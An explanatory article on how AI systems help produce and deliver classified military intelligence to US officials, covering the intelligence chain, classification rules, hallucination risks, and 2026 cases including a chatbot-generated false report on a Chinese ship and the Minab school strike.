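# AI systems that supply classified military intelligence to government officials: authority, trust and limits

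## How intelligence reaches government leaders and where AI enters

Military intelligence is information about foreign forces, weapons and plans that a government gathers and assesses to help its leaders and commanders decide what to do. For most of its history, people did nearly all the work of judging what the information meant, and they put their names to their conclusions and explained them to whoever had to act. AI systems now do some of this work. They pick out vehicles in satellite images, translate and summarise intercepted messages, draft reports and answer officials' questions. Some of their output reaches commanders and national leaders with little or no human analysis. People disagree about whether governments should allow this, and on what terms.

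Most of the public evidence is American, so the American system is the example here. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* lists 18 member organisations, from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to the intelligence arm of the Coast Guard. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* identifies their readers as those Congress named in the National Security Act: the president, the National Security Council, heads of departments and agencies, senior military commanders and Congress itself. A principal is a senior official who receives intelligence and makes decisions. The intelligence chain consists of the people and offices through which information reaches the principal.

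Two kinds of intelligence collection matter most for AI because both produce far more material than people can review. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals such as radar. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is mainly responsible for geospatial intelligence, which comes from satellite and aerial images and location data.

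### One intercept, from collection to briefing

In an invented case, a foreign naval officer radios a port to say that a freighter must sail on Thursday night with "the equipment" on board, and an American station picks up the message.

In *How We Found Bin Laden*, a 2024 podcast episode from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency's director of operations, Natalie Laing, said the NSA can collect a signal only if it is foreign and the White House or the Director of National Intelligence has set a requirement for it. The officials who set the requirement are responsible for the choice of target, while the collectors are responsible for staying within the law. Laing said the agency tests everyone who handles such material on the legal rules each year and audits their work through random and deliberate checks.

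At this point the station holds a recording in a foreign language, possibly encrypted. This is raw intelligence, meaning material that no analyst has yet assessed. Technicians decode the recording if necessary, and a linguist translates it. The linguist is responsible for the choice of English words, which matters a good deal if the word for "equipment" can also mean "weapons".

A signals analyst then works out who was speaking, whether that officer can order a ship to sail, and how similar earlier messages turned out. The resulting report rests on one type of collection. An "all-source" analyst, who draws on every type available, compares it with satellite images of the berth, shipping records and perhaps an account from an agent in the port. If the images show crates of the right size, this analyst may write that the freighter is probably carrying missile parts, give the reasons, and say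 what else the crates could hold. The analyst is accountable for the word "probably", which appears in none of the sources. The analyst may also ask for another satellite pass before Thursday, which sends the work back to collection.

A senior analyst or editor then reviews the draft against the service's written analytic standards, and specialists in other agencies may object or add to it. Whoever approves the text commits the agency to it. Once the agency formally issues the assessment, it is finished intelligence. The CIA, in *The intelligence cycle*, describes the whole sequence as a system of checks and balances.

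An official separately decides who may read the report and in what form, since a version that quotes the message would also reveal that Americans can hear that radio link. The report may then be delivered on paper, on a screen or in person; the President's Daily Brief is the best-known example. A briefer chooses what to present first, explains it, and takes any questions he or she cannot answer back to the analysts. The briefer is responsible for conveying the report's "probably" without making it sound more or less certain. The principal decides whether to have the ship stopped and is responsible for that decision.

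In practice, agencies divide the same work into five or six steps, the steps overlap, and urgent items move ahead of others. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, told the Defense Writers Group (2024) that the American watch network, the duty officers who monitor incoming reports around the clock, exists to move bad news up to the president fast, with "no filtering". He described more routine work in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, a public interview from November 2024. He said that his staff typically finished their overnight products, for some of the highest levels of government, by 4:00 in the morning, and that he questioned the analysts about them at 8:45. Even in a chain made up of people, a leader may therefore read a report that some of the senior people have not examined.

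### Classification levels and need-to-know

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels of classification according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from an unauthorised disclosure. Confidential means damage to national security, Secret means serious damage and Top Secret means exceptionally grave damage. Only an original classification authority, an official authorised in writing, can first classify a piece of information. An analyst who later paraphrases the information carries the marking forward under their own name or identifier.

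A Top Secret clearance alone does not give a person access to every Top Secret document. Under the order, a person needs a favourable decision on eligibility from an agency head or a delegate, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. Need-to-know is a determination within the executive branch that the person requires specific information to carry out or assist a lawful and authorised government function. An admiral responsible for a different ocean may hold the right clearance but have no need to know what is in the freighter report. Access therefore depends on both the reader and the item, which is in tension with the design of AI search tools, since they are more useful the more material they can reach.

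### What the models do

An image-recognition model takes in the numbers that make up a picture and returns labels, such as "ship" or "launcher", each with a position and usually a score. Engineers train it on many images in which people have already marked the objects, adjusting its internal values until its labels match theirs. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Whitworth described this marking, called data labelling, as a way to share with the model the skill of analysts with thirty or forty years of experience. He said that in face recognition at an airport the face fills about 80 percent of the picture, while his agency looks for objects that fill roughly two hundred-thousandths of one percent, a figure he said he had blurred on purpose. At that scale a model can easily miss an object or mislabel a shadow, and Whitworth warned the Defense Writers Group that clever adversaries would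 confound both the training data and the results.

A large language model processes text, and many current ones also accept images. Engineers train it to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. To write an answer, it computes a probability for each possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. A commercial model has not been trained on last night's intercepts, so an agency has to connect it to them. Software splits the classified documents into passages and indexes them. When an official asks a question, the software finds the passages that best match it and adds them to the model's input with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. Newer systems run several searches in a row, basing each on the results of the last. The software has to enforce need-to-know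 during the search, by holding back passages that the person asking may not see, because a model can repeat anything in its input.

A hallucination is a false statement that the model produces in the same confident form as a true one. The model selects likely text, which is often but not always true. If the passages give the freighter's name and sailing day but not its cargo, the model may still answer a question about the cargo with "missile components", because those words are common in writing about such ships. Supplying documents reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. The search may miss the passage that matters, and the model may merge two ships with similar names, omit a "possibly", or cite a report that does not support the sentence. Enemy deception is a separate problem. If the naval officer knew that Americans were listening and lied, an accurate summary of the message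 will contain the lie, and comparing the summary with the transcript will not reveal it.

### Four routes to a principal

AI output can reach a principal in four ways, and they differ in how much of the human chain is left in between.

In the most conservative arrangement, an analyst uses AI while preparing a report. The model finds documents, counts ships or proposes wording, and the analyst corrects the result and signs it. Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that the staff time needed for one NGA product had fallen from about 600 hours to about 200, which he credited to computer vision and better archiving. Formally, every office in the chain still does its part. How much assurance the signature gives depends on how much of the underlying material the analyst has looked at.

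An agency can also release the system's report without an analyst having written or reviewed its content. Such a report is a machine-generated product. Whitworth said in the same interview that computer vision makes detections and sometimes produces "automatic findings and text". If software sends such text straight to a commander's screen, nobody assesses it before the commander, who may act on it.

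An official can also question the system directly, without an analyst or a briefer in between. The official gets an answer within seconds, at any hour, and can keep asking, but loses a person who might point out that the question rests on a mistake. "Which missiles is the freighter carrying?" assumes that there are missiles, and the system will retrieve different passages for it than for "What is the freighter carrying?" Unless the system keeps a record that others can inspect, nobody else will know what answer the official read.

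Finally, a system may report something that nobody asked for. Software that monitors incoming intercepts and images around the clock could detect that the freighter has changed course and alert the principal's office. Human duty officers do this too, but they decide in the moment to wake someone and can explain why. With software, the alert may depend on a threshold that an engineer set months earlier, or on a language model's response to an instruction as loose as "flag anything urgent". The items the system doesn't report also matter, and they are harder to check because the principal has no reason to ask about them.

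These routes can mix. An unrequested alert may go to an analyst first, and the documents a principal's chatbot searches may include an analyst's finished report.

### Permission, truth and responsibility

Arguments about AI-supplied intelligence tend to confuse three separate questions: who may authorise the advice, whether it is true, and who answers for it. An alert that correctly identifies missile parts on a freighter is improper if it goes to an aide with no need to know. A tool that has an agency head's approval and sends its output only to cleared readers may still report missile parts when the crates hold pumps. If a navy boards the ship because of that report, the tool's approval does not settle who is responsible for the error. It could be the official who let the tool into service, the engineer who set its threshold, the company that supplied the model or the commander who ordered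 the boarding.

Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations about Maven, the NGA's programme for finding possible targets with computer vision, Whitworth said that accountability stays with a human, specifically a commander. He called Maven an aid to decisions rather than a decision-maker. His rule clearly assigns accountability for the decision to strike or board. It is less useful for assigning accountability for the intelligence report, because a commander who receives a false finding in good faith did not write it and may have had no way to check it. In the older chain, an analyst and a reviewer were accountable for the report.

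The main positions on AI in the chain differ on how to fill this gap. Supporters of direct delivery say leaders should receive AI findings without waiting for an analyst, because delay and human filtering can do more harm than the errors analysts would catch. Defenders of the named analyst say an identifiable person must examine the evidence and take responsibility for the conclusion before any judgement reaches a leader. Advocates of outside checks say leaders should not rely on an AI system until people independent of both its supplier and the agency using it have tested it.

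## Two intelligence failures in the 2026 Iran war

During the U.S.-Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American intelligence failed at least twice in cases that involved AI. On the first day, American missiles hit a school in the town of Minab that a military database still listed as a naval facility. Later that spring, a false report that an analyst had prepared with a chatbot nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Nearly everything publicly known about the causes of either failure comes from anonymous sources quoted by journalists.

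### The false report on a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN disclosed that an intelligence report had circulated across the American military in the spring, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was transporting components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relied on four people familiar with the episode. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) set out their account for the shipping news site gCaptain.

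The incident began when an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the American military's special forces, asked an AI chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest, the document that lists a vessel's declared cargo. That reporting came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The simplest check was to read the manifest entry and, if it was unclear, ask the Pacific branch about it. Nobody has said publicly whether the analyst did so.

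The chatbot's answer combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. Retellings of CNN's story differ on how the intercepts got into the answer. The Hindustan Times wrote that the chatbot drew on signals intelligence held by the government, whereas The Indian Express wrote that the analyst entered both kinds of information. If the chatbot selected the intercepts, the analyst may never have seen them. In either case, someone needed to trace each claim in the answer to the intercept or public record that supported it. That requires provenance, a record of where each claim came from and what people or software did to it afterwards. An all-source analyst could also have compared the claim about the cargo with other intelligence, such as images of the ship at its last port. It is not known whether anyone made either check.

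The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews described the result as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. They have some reason to, because when people produce these reports, the format usually means that an analyst has weighed the sources and an editor has questioned the draft. A language model can reproduce the headings and measured wording without anyone having done that work. It is unknown whether an editor saw this report, but one who asked for the evidence behind the sentence about the cargo would have had a good chance of stopping it at this stage.

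The analyst sent the report out, and it spread through the military. A supervisor with authority over its release could have held it until someone confirmed the cargo, but no public account identifies anyone who approved it. TechRadar, in *It almost started a war*, noted the lack of information on what verification procedures anyone applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation. The analyst may not have broken any rule. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military use different AI tools under different instructions, with no single set of rules for verifying the output.

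Its readers had the next chance to catch the error. A claim that a Chinese ship is carrying nuclear components is serious enough to justify asking for the sources before sending anyone to intercept it. Instead, the military began preparing. Aircraft were already in the air and, according to two of CNN's four sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and halted the operation.

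This late check worked, and it is the only one that anyone is known to have made. It is less clear whether it was a required step before any boarding or happened because one person had a doubt. Most retellings credit "officials", while The Indian Express credited more experienced analysts. The outcome depended heavily on luck if one person happened to have a doubt, whereas a required step should catch the next report of this kind as well.

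The episode also followed the most conservative of the four routes by which AI output can reach a principal. A human analyst asked the question, handled the answer and distributed the report. This did not prevent the error, which was not caught until someone went back to the sources.

### What remains unknown about the ship

CNN could not determine which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. There are many candidates, because the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy pushed AI tools out to its whole workforce, and Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists arrangements with several suppliers, including SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Amazon. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. The distinction still matters for security, because typing classified intercepts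 into a public chatbot would itself be a serious breach.

CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying, which makes the error hard to diagnose. One source called the report "entirely false", and several outlets described the mistake as a hallucination. The public evidence does not show whether the model made up the cargo or misread an ambiguous entry, for example by taking industrial pumps for centrifuge parts. Better access to documents might prevent a made-up cargo, but a misreading would call for someone who knows the equipment.

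*Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, in the Argentine outlet Perfil, notes that the ship's name and the exact date are also missing. It adds that too little public evidence exists to judge whether the operation would have led to a clash between the United States and China. The much-quoted remark that the report "almost started a war" is therefore an insider's opinion about what might have followed.

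Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's requests for comment. A syndicated story, NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*, reported that Central Command (Centcom), which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. The closest known thing to an official account is a statement that an unnamed Defense Department official gave for The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. The official neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning and is committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs.

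News organisations in several countries have repeated the story, but the versions cited here all rely on CNN's four sources. Treating these versions as independent confirmation would be a mistake that intelligence analysts call circular reporting. Retellings have also introduced errors. TechRadar reported in its headline that the ship carried "nuclear arms", but CNN had reported components of a weapons programme. CNN's account deserves to be taken seriously because it is detailed and the Pentagon has not disputed it, but it is still a single report.

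### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, ordered an investigation, which began in March. Most of what is known about its findings comes from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published their accounts in *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (June 2026) and, more fully, in *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026).

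The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Commercially available evidence that the site had changed was therefore almost a decade old by the time of the strike.

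According to the Los Angeles Times account from June, at least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. The building came up for review several more times in later years, but no one corrected the database. The New York Times had reported earlier that the analyst also told one other person, and that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images.

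The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering updates by hand. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but the move is years behind schedule. At least two of the tools analysts use to comment on images have historically not been linked to MIDB. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for lists of targets and of places that forces must not strike. One outdated entry could therefore keep the school available as a target and also leave it off the no-strike list.

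The mistake could still have been caught later. Once a command has a list of targets, its commander may start an optional process called target vetting, in which officials test the intelligence behind each target, look at new images and discuss disagreements about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom vetted targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* noted that it is unclear whether Centcom used this particular process. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the military's Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

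Specialists in civilian harm, who map the civilians around a target and propose less dangerous ways to strike it, could also have reviewed the Minab site. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that none of these specialists did. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the units that do this work. Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one, and the command had decided not to involve it in planning. Such reviews were routine by then but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

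All of this happened under severe time pressure. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

### What AI did and did not do at Minab

The AI in this case was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 streams of data and helps commanders plan and run operations. It is much broader than the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's computer-vision programme, which is also called Maven. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the Minab site was entered into the system under its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

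The officials mainly criticized the people using the software. They said some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the data, but that users often have a different idea of what a tool does. If both accounts are accurate, some personnel relied on a check that the software did not perform and Palantir had never promised.

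Several stronger claims about AI and the strike have no public support. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* said there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack the school. The Decoder cited earlier reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Those reports do not establish that Claude assessed the Minab entry or had any information that would have exposed the error. It is also not publicly known whether Maven recommended the site because a model ranked it or because planners had already made it a priority. Lawmakers and others have asked whether a human verified the target, but Air Force Times reported that officials had not answered the question.

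After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts want automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. Such a check might well have flagged the Minab site, which operated openly as a school, so the case is hard to use simply as an argument against AI in targeting.

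### How many people died

Death tolls vary by source, partly, it seems, because the total has been confused with the number of children. Bloomberg's sources in June put the toll at nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children, while its September account put it at more than 150, including at least 123 children. In November, *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeated a figure from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, of 168 dead, including 123 children aged 7 to 12.

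Other accounts give 168 as the number of children alone. The Pakistani broadcaster ARY News, in *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), reported 168 students and 14 teachers killed. Al-Ahed News' *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack* reports that Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, also spoke of 168 murdered children, but it cites Iranian reports of at least 155 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Mehr News Agency's *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* puts the total at 175, including 26 teachers. The more detailed accounts mostly give 120 to 123 children. The total is less certain, and the figure of 168 children may have begun as a count of everyone who died.

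### Official accounts of the strike

ARY News appears to have been wrong when it reported in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility. Its source, a New York Times story, described preliminary findings that Centcom had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. In September, the Los Angeles Times reported that the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump had at first suggested that Iran was to blame, although weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. In July he said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

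The investigators submitted their report in April, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, and Centcom then began reviewing it. In July, Frankel (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* that the full story was still unknown. CNN reported that the military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By late September the Pentagon had neither released the investigation nor given a date for its release, and a spokesperson said only that the incident remained under investigation.

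The main formal public finding comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In November, Iran said it had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, which could eventually make more evidence public.

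### An invented finding and a lost one

On the available evidence, the chatbot introduced a false finding about the Chinese ship into the intelligence chain, and no person had reached that finding before. In the Minab case, a person had reached the right finding, or something close to it, seven years earlier, but it was lost along the chain, and Maven processed the older record that it should have replaced.

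AI therefore bears more of the blame for the false report on the ship than for the error at Minab. The ship report would probably not have existed without the chatbot, although an analyst can misread a manifest unaided. The entry for Minab would still have been wrong without Maven. Slower work might have given someone time to look at a recent image, but reviewers had already overlooked the same building several times when they weren't rushed.

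The two errors also call for different checks. Asking for the source of the claim about the ship's cargo would have exposed the error, because the underlying intelligence did not support the claim. Asking the same about Minab would have led to an entry in the official database, which would have made the target look sound. Only further information could have corrected that error, such as a current satellite image, a public map or the analyst's remark from 2019. Requiring a source for every claim in an AI-assisted report would therefore do much to prevent unsupported claims but very little to catch outdated records that are cited correctly.

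The two cases also differed in how much time there was to catch a mistake. The ship was a single alarming case, and officials could call the aircraft back. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets in a day, and nobody could reverse the strike once the missiles had hit. A final check of the evidence is a reasonable safeguard when a few people are considering one operation, but a poor one when a command is approving targets faster than anyone can examine them, a pace that AI makes easier to reach.

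Both cases complicate the argument over whether a human analyst should stand between AI and a leader. An analyst was involved in the ship report, but it was still false. At Minab an analyst did the job well but left the remark in a tool that the people choosing targets could not see. Palantir's new checks will help with the next such site only if the software can read the warning wherever an analyst has recorded it.

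## The case for sending AI findings directly to leaders

People who want AI findings to go straight to leaders can cite cases like the analyst's missed remark about Minab, because information can get lost at each extra person or office in the intelligence chain. Their main argument, though, is that satellites and listening stations collect far more than analysts can look at, warnings lose value while they wait for review, and rivals such as China will not hold back until American agencies catch up.

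Whitworth, while director of the NGA, and Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, have both come close to making this case in public. But both expect people to keep an important role, so neither makes the full case for direct delivery.

### More data than people can read

Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, told an industry audience that the NGA kept more than 290 petabytes (290 million gigabytes) of data in Amazon's cloud. By Amazon's figures, this was more than all the other intelligence agencies stored there. He also spoke of "millions of detects" a day, meaning places where a model has marked something in an image. If analysts spent thirty seconds on each, about 1,040 of them would need a full eight-hour shift to review one million detections.

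Given numbers like these, the realistic alternative to a machine's finding is, for many images, that nobody looks at them, although critics tend to compare the finding with a careful analyst's judgement. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, Whitworth said that computer vision lets his agency search more land and sea, and do so faster, for things that other countries are trying to hide. A model that finds seven out of ten hidden launchers is more useful than an analyst who never opens the images, provided that its false alarms don't overwhelm the people who have to respond to them.

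This argument alone doesn't justify direct delivery, though, because software could go through a million detections, discard nearly all of them and pass a few hundred to analysts, who would have time to examine each one. The Pentagon planned roughly this in 2017, when it set up the task force behind Project Maven. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* recounts that the software was supposed to make a first pass and help people decide what to look at. Sending the results to a leader without any review needs a further justification, which is usually speed.

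### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Whitworth said in his keynote that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes in a recent exercise. He also said that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with 20 people using Maven, had matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000, and that Army leaders wanted units to make a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That pace leaves no time for an analyst to write up every finding and an editor to review it.

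Lidovky.cz's *Trump konzultoval únos Madura s Muskovým chatbotem Grok. Je důvtipný, chválil ho*, citing The Hill, reports a more dramatic claim by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. He said in June that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had enabled American forces to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran, or about one every three minutes. The administration used his statement in court to defend xAI's data centre near Memphis in a lawsuit over pollution from its turbines, so it had an interest in presenting Grok as essential. The figure also doesn't show how many of the targets the military had identified correctly.

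Direct delivery makes most sense when a leader has only minutes to act and can reverse the action if the warning proves false. If software detects a mobile launcher leaving its shelter, the launcher may be gone before an analyst finishes checking. Moving ships out of range or putting air defences on alert does relatively little harm if the detection was wrong. Leaders already accept some unreviewed reports for this reason, such as the bad news that duty officers pass straight to the president. Supporters can reasonably say they want software to do the same.

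The argument is weaker when there is time to check or when the action is hard to undo. In the hypothetical freighter case, an analyst who sees the intercept on Tuesday has two days before the ship sails on Thursday to look at the berth and ask what else the crates might hold. Nobody has explained publicly why the false report on the Chinese ship could not have waited for a call to the office that held the original reporting.

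Whitworth also allowed an exception to his own position. According to Breaking Defense, he said that people must accept help with so much data, but that in situations such as targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a model may need to accept that "a human needs to double check". In his keynote he described warning, targeting and safety as the core of the NGA's work. If his exception applies across those three fields, it covers most of the findings that a president or commander would urgently want.

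### Rivals and the pace of adoption

Ellis has made the argument about rivals most directly. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports his view that AI is vital to keeping the United States' intelligence lead over China. In the same speech, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said whoever best uses AI models will wield "enormous power". On this view, a service that insists on human review of everything will learn of events after its rivals have acted on them.

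This argument has some force in cyber conflict, the field Ellis was discussing, where attacks can unfold faster than people can follow. It applies less clearly to the rest of intelligence. A rival that sends unchecked findings to its leaders gives them mistakes sooner as well as warnings, and the United States gains nothing by copying the mistakes. The pressure to keep up with China is a good reason to buy and test these systems quickly, but it is little help in deciding which of their findings should skip review. The false report about the Chinese ship shows how a mistaken finding could itself start a confrontation with China.

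### Reports that no human has touched

The NGA already practises a form of direct delivery. In 2025 Whitworth told a conference in Washington that the agency had adopted a standard template for products made by AI. The template carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* repeats the announcement, but Breaking Defense's report is fuller.

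Whitworth said that no human takes part in producing or sending out these products, which he called "100 percent machine-generated". He said combatant commanders, the secretary of defense and the president need to know this so they can assess what they read and perhaps ask more questions. He suggested that the NGA was the first American intelligence agency to use such a label routinely.

According to Whitworth, the label also includes a matrix that shows whether a machine handled dissemination (releasing the product to readers) or exploitation (extracting information from the image). An NGA spokesperson said that software fills in these details for each product and that they let readers quickly understand what part machines played. The agency declined to publish an image of the template or its full text.

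Whitworth's two descriptions do not fit together perfectly. If machines did all the work on every labelled product, there would be little need for a matrix showing which steps they had performed. The template may also go on products that an analyst wrote and software only distributed, or the matrix may record different kinds of automation. The difference matters to readers because automatic delivery of an analyst's finding raises far fewer doubts than automatic analysis of an image.

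The public also does not know how many of these products the NGA sends out, what they cover, or how often one reaches the president before an analyst has seen it. A daily count of ships in a port and an alert about a missile launcher could carry the same heading. Whitworth said in his Cipher Brief interview that, after almost 36 years in targeting, he always looks for several overlapping sources before he is confident of an identification. An automatic report based on images alone may reach a leader without the confirmation Whitworth would want.

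### The CIA's first AI-generated report

Ellis disclosed on 9 April 2026 that the CIA had produced its first AI-generated intelligence report. He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy organisation. According to Defense One, he said this happened the previous year, when the agency had more than 300 AI projects.

News organisations described the report differently. Defense One wrote only that the agency had "used AI" to generate it. Semafor wrote that AI had created it without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called it fully autonomous. These descriptions could mean that an analyst chose the question, selected the documents and left the writing to a model, or that a system detected something in new material and wrote it up unprompted. The second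 would be a much bigger change in how the CIA works.

The CIA has not made public what the report was about, who received it, or whether it went to anyone outside the agency. It is also not known whether someone checked the text after the model wrote it, or how accurate it was. It may have been an internal experiment. According to Whitworth, the NGA's label was already on machine-made products in 2025, which casts doubt on Semafor's suggestion that the CIA's report may have been the first intelligence report written with no human involvement. It may still have been the first to consist of written analysis rather than image detections with some text attached, but that is a guess.

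The report is therefore weak evidence for direct delivery. It shows that the CIA was willing to let a model produce a report and to tell the public so, but a single report with no known readers cannot show that leaders are better off receiving such reports unreviewed. Ellis did not propose that they should. He said that in the coming years AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft and edit, and Government Executive (2026) reported that humans would remain part of the process. His longer-term plans come closer to direct delivery. Within a decade, he said, the CIA will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", and officers will manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

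### AI tools across the Pentagon

The Pentagon has instead given AI tools to its own staff. Its January 2026 strategy aims to make leading AI models available to the whole department at all classification levels. The department provides access mainly through GenAI.mil, an internal platform where military and civilian staff can use commercial language models.

Most work on such a platform, such as shortening a memo or comparing two contracts, has nothing to do with intelligence. But access at the higher classification levels does affect the intelligence chain. An officer using a model on a secret network, connected to secret documents, can ask what a foreign navy is doing and get an answer that looks much like an analyst's assessment. That officer may be a general commanding forces, who can get the answer without any agency deciding to send a machine-generated product. The answer will have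 no standard marking unless someone has built one into the tool.

Supporters would count wide access as a gain, since people who need an answer can get it without waiting for an analyst. But the false report on the Chinese ship began in much the same way, when one person asked a chatbot a question. Wide access also makes direct delivery harder to track. The NGA could in principle count its labelled products and check them later, whereas answers spread over many thousands of private sessions are much harder to review unless the platform keeps them and somebody reads them.

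### Trump's reported questions to Grok

A bolder version of this position is that leaders should question the AI themselves. In the best-known example, President Trump reportedly asked Grok about capturing Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, a few weeks before American forces captured him.

The claim comes from Eric Cortellessa's TIME article *What Trump Has Built*, published on 1 October 2026. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) attributes it to an official who attended a previously undisclosed Oval Office meeting between Trump and Musk in December 2025. According to this official, Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, and also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was a "deeply unpopular dictator" and that many Venezuelans would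 likely celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, Venezuelans celebrated, and Trump reportedly concluded that Grok was "ingenious".

Many outlets have repeated the story, but all their accounts come from TIME, which relied on one unnamed official. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that an unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. That statement does not address whether the session took place.

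Even if the account is accurate, it does not show that Grok influenced the decision. Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat pe*, which carries a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, notes that nothing TIME published indicates the chatbot recommended the capture, although a TechCrunch headline said Grok had reportedly encouraged it. The timing also suggests that the policy was already under way. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Capture de Maduro* (2026) recalls that Trump publicly confirmed on 15 October 2025 that he had authorised covert CIA operations in Venezuela, but would not say whether the aim was to remove Maduro. The Korea Times wrote that no evidence had emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, and IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats After Report He Asked AI How Venezuelans* cited a similar judgement by Euronews.

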